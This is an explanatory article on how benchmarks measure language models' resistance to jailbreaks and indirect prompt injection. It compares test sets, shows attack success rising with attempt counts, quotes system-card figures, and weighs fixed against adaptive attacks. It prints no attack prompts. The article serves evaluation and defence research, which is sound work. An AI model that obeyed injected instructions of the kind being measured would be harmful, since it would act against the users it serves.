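| Benchmark | Test prompts | Attempts | How it decides success | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Public requests | Depends on the attack | Trained classifier | Researchers can run their own |
| JailbreakBench | Public requests | Depends on the attack | Language model | Researchers submit them with their prompts |
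| *Jailbreak Foundry* | Existing public sets | Adjustable | Choice of judges | Software adds them from papers |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 requests, with secret attack versions | One response per prompt | Several language models | Organisers add published attacks |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | 1,130 selected attacks | Results for 1, 10 and 15 | Whether the harmful action occurs | Competition supplied the attacks |

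The number of attempts can change which attack looks strongest. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when they limited both to at most five responses per request. They also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Maple and colleagues combine attacks by averaging over all the attack prompts, and three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Robust accuracy, by contrast, can never exceed clean accuracy. To get the same guarantee, a benchmark for language models would have to count a request as broken if either the plain version or any attack version produced a harmful answer. It would also need a more accurate judge, because every extra response is another chance for a false alarm.

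### What developers report

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives these success rates on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the other models through public services that may include such safeguards, so the setup did not give the Claude models an obvious advantage.

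The card also reports an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The share of scenarios broken is closer to robust accuracy because it counts a scenario as broken after one success. If every attempt had an independent 0.56% chance, the attacker would have broken about 67% of scenarios. The actual share was lower because the successes were concentrated in the easier scenarios. The attacker was trained on earlier models, so one trained directly on Opus 5 might break more.

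Attack success rates can rise sharply with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, reported a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, in a test where the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

OpenAI's figures come from different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own evaluation. Most of the difference between this figure and the 20.0% in Anthropic's card comes from counting one attempt rather than 15. OpenAI also reports that its newer model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is useful evidence of improvement on that set, but it cannot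 be compared with Anthropic's prompt-injection results.

### The case for and against fixed test sets

A fixed set of prompts takes little work to run because nobody has to design or train an attacker for each model. Other researchers can repeat the test if they have the prompts, and developers can use it to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness. A fixed set also allows comparisons between companies and over time, as the Indirect Prompt Injection results show. A high attack success rate is strong evidence of a weakness if the successes are real.

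A low success rate on a fixed set of attack prompts is much weaker evidence of robustness than a high rate is of vulnerability, because the prompts may be out of date. AutoAttack also follows a fixed procedure, but it computes new perturbations for each model. Using a fixed prompt set is more like testing a new image classifier only on images made to fool older ones.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful aims and counted a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. The models blocked nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

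Fixed test sets also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic retired an earlier prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reduced a jailbreak set by removing examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. The remaining examples separate the models better, but the scores are no longer comparable with results on the full set.

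Developers can also train on public prompts, deliberately or by accident, and improve their scores without making the model more robust to other attacks. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret partly for this reason and partly to avoid helping attackers. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test without special access, and it does not make the attacks adaptive.

Replacing a test that is no longer useful makes results harder to compare over time. The average rise in unsafe responses under attack was 19.8 points in an earlier MLCommons release and 7.57 points in version 1.0, but the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced a set of conversations about influence operations and began to count partial help as harmful. Developers can keep results comparable by running older models on the new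 test, if those models are still available.
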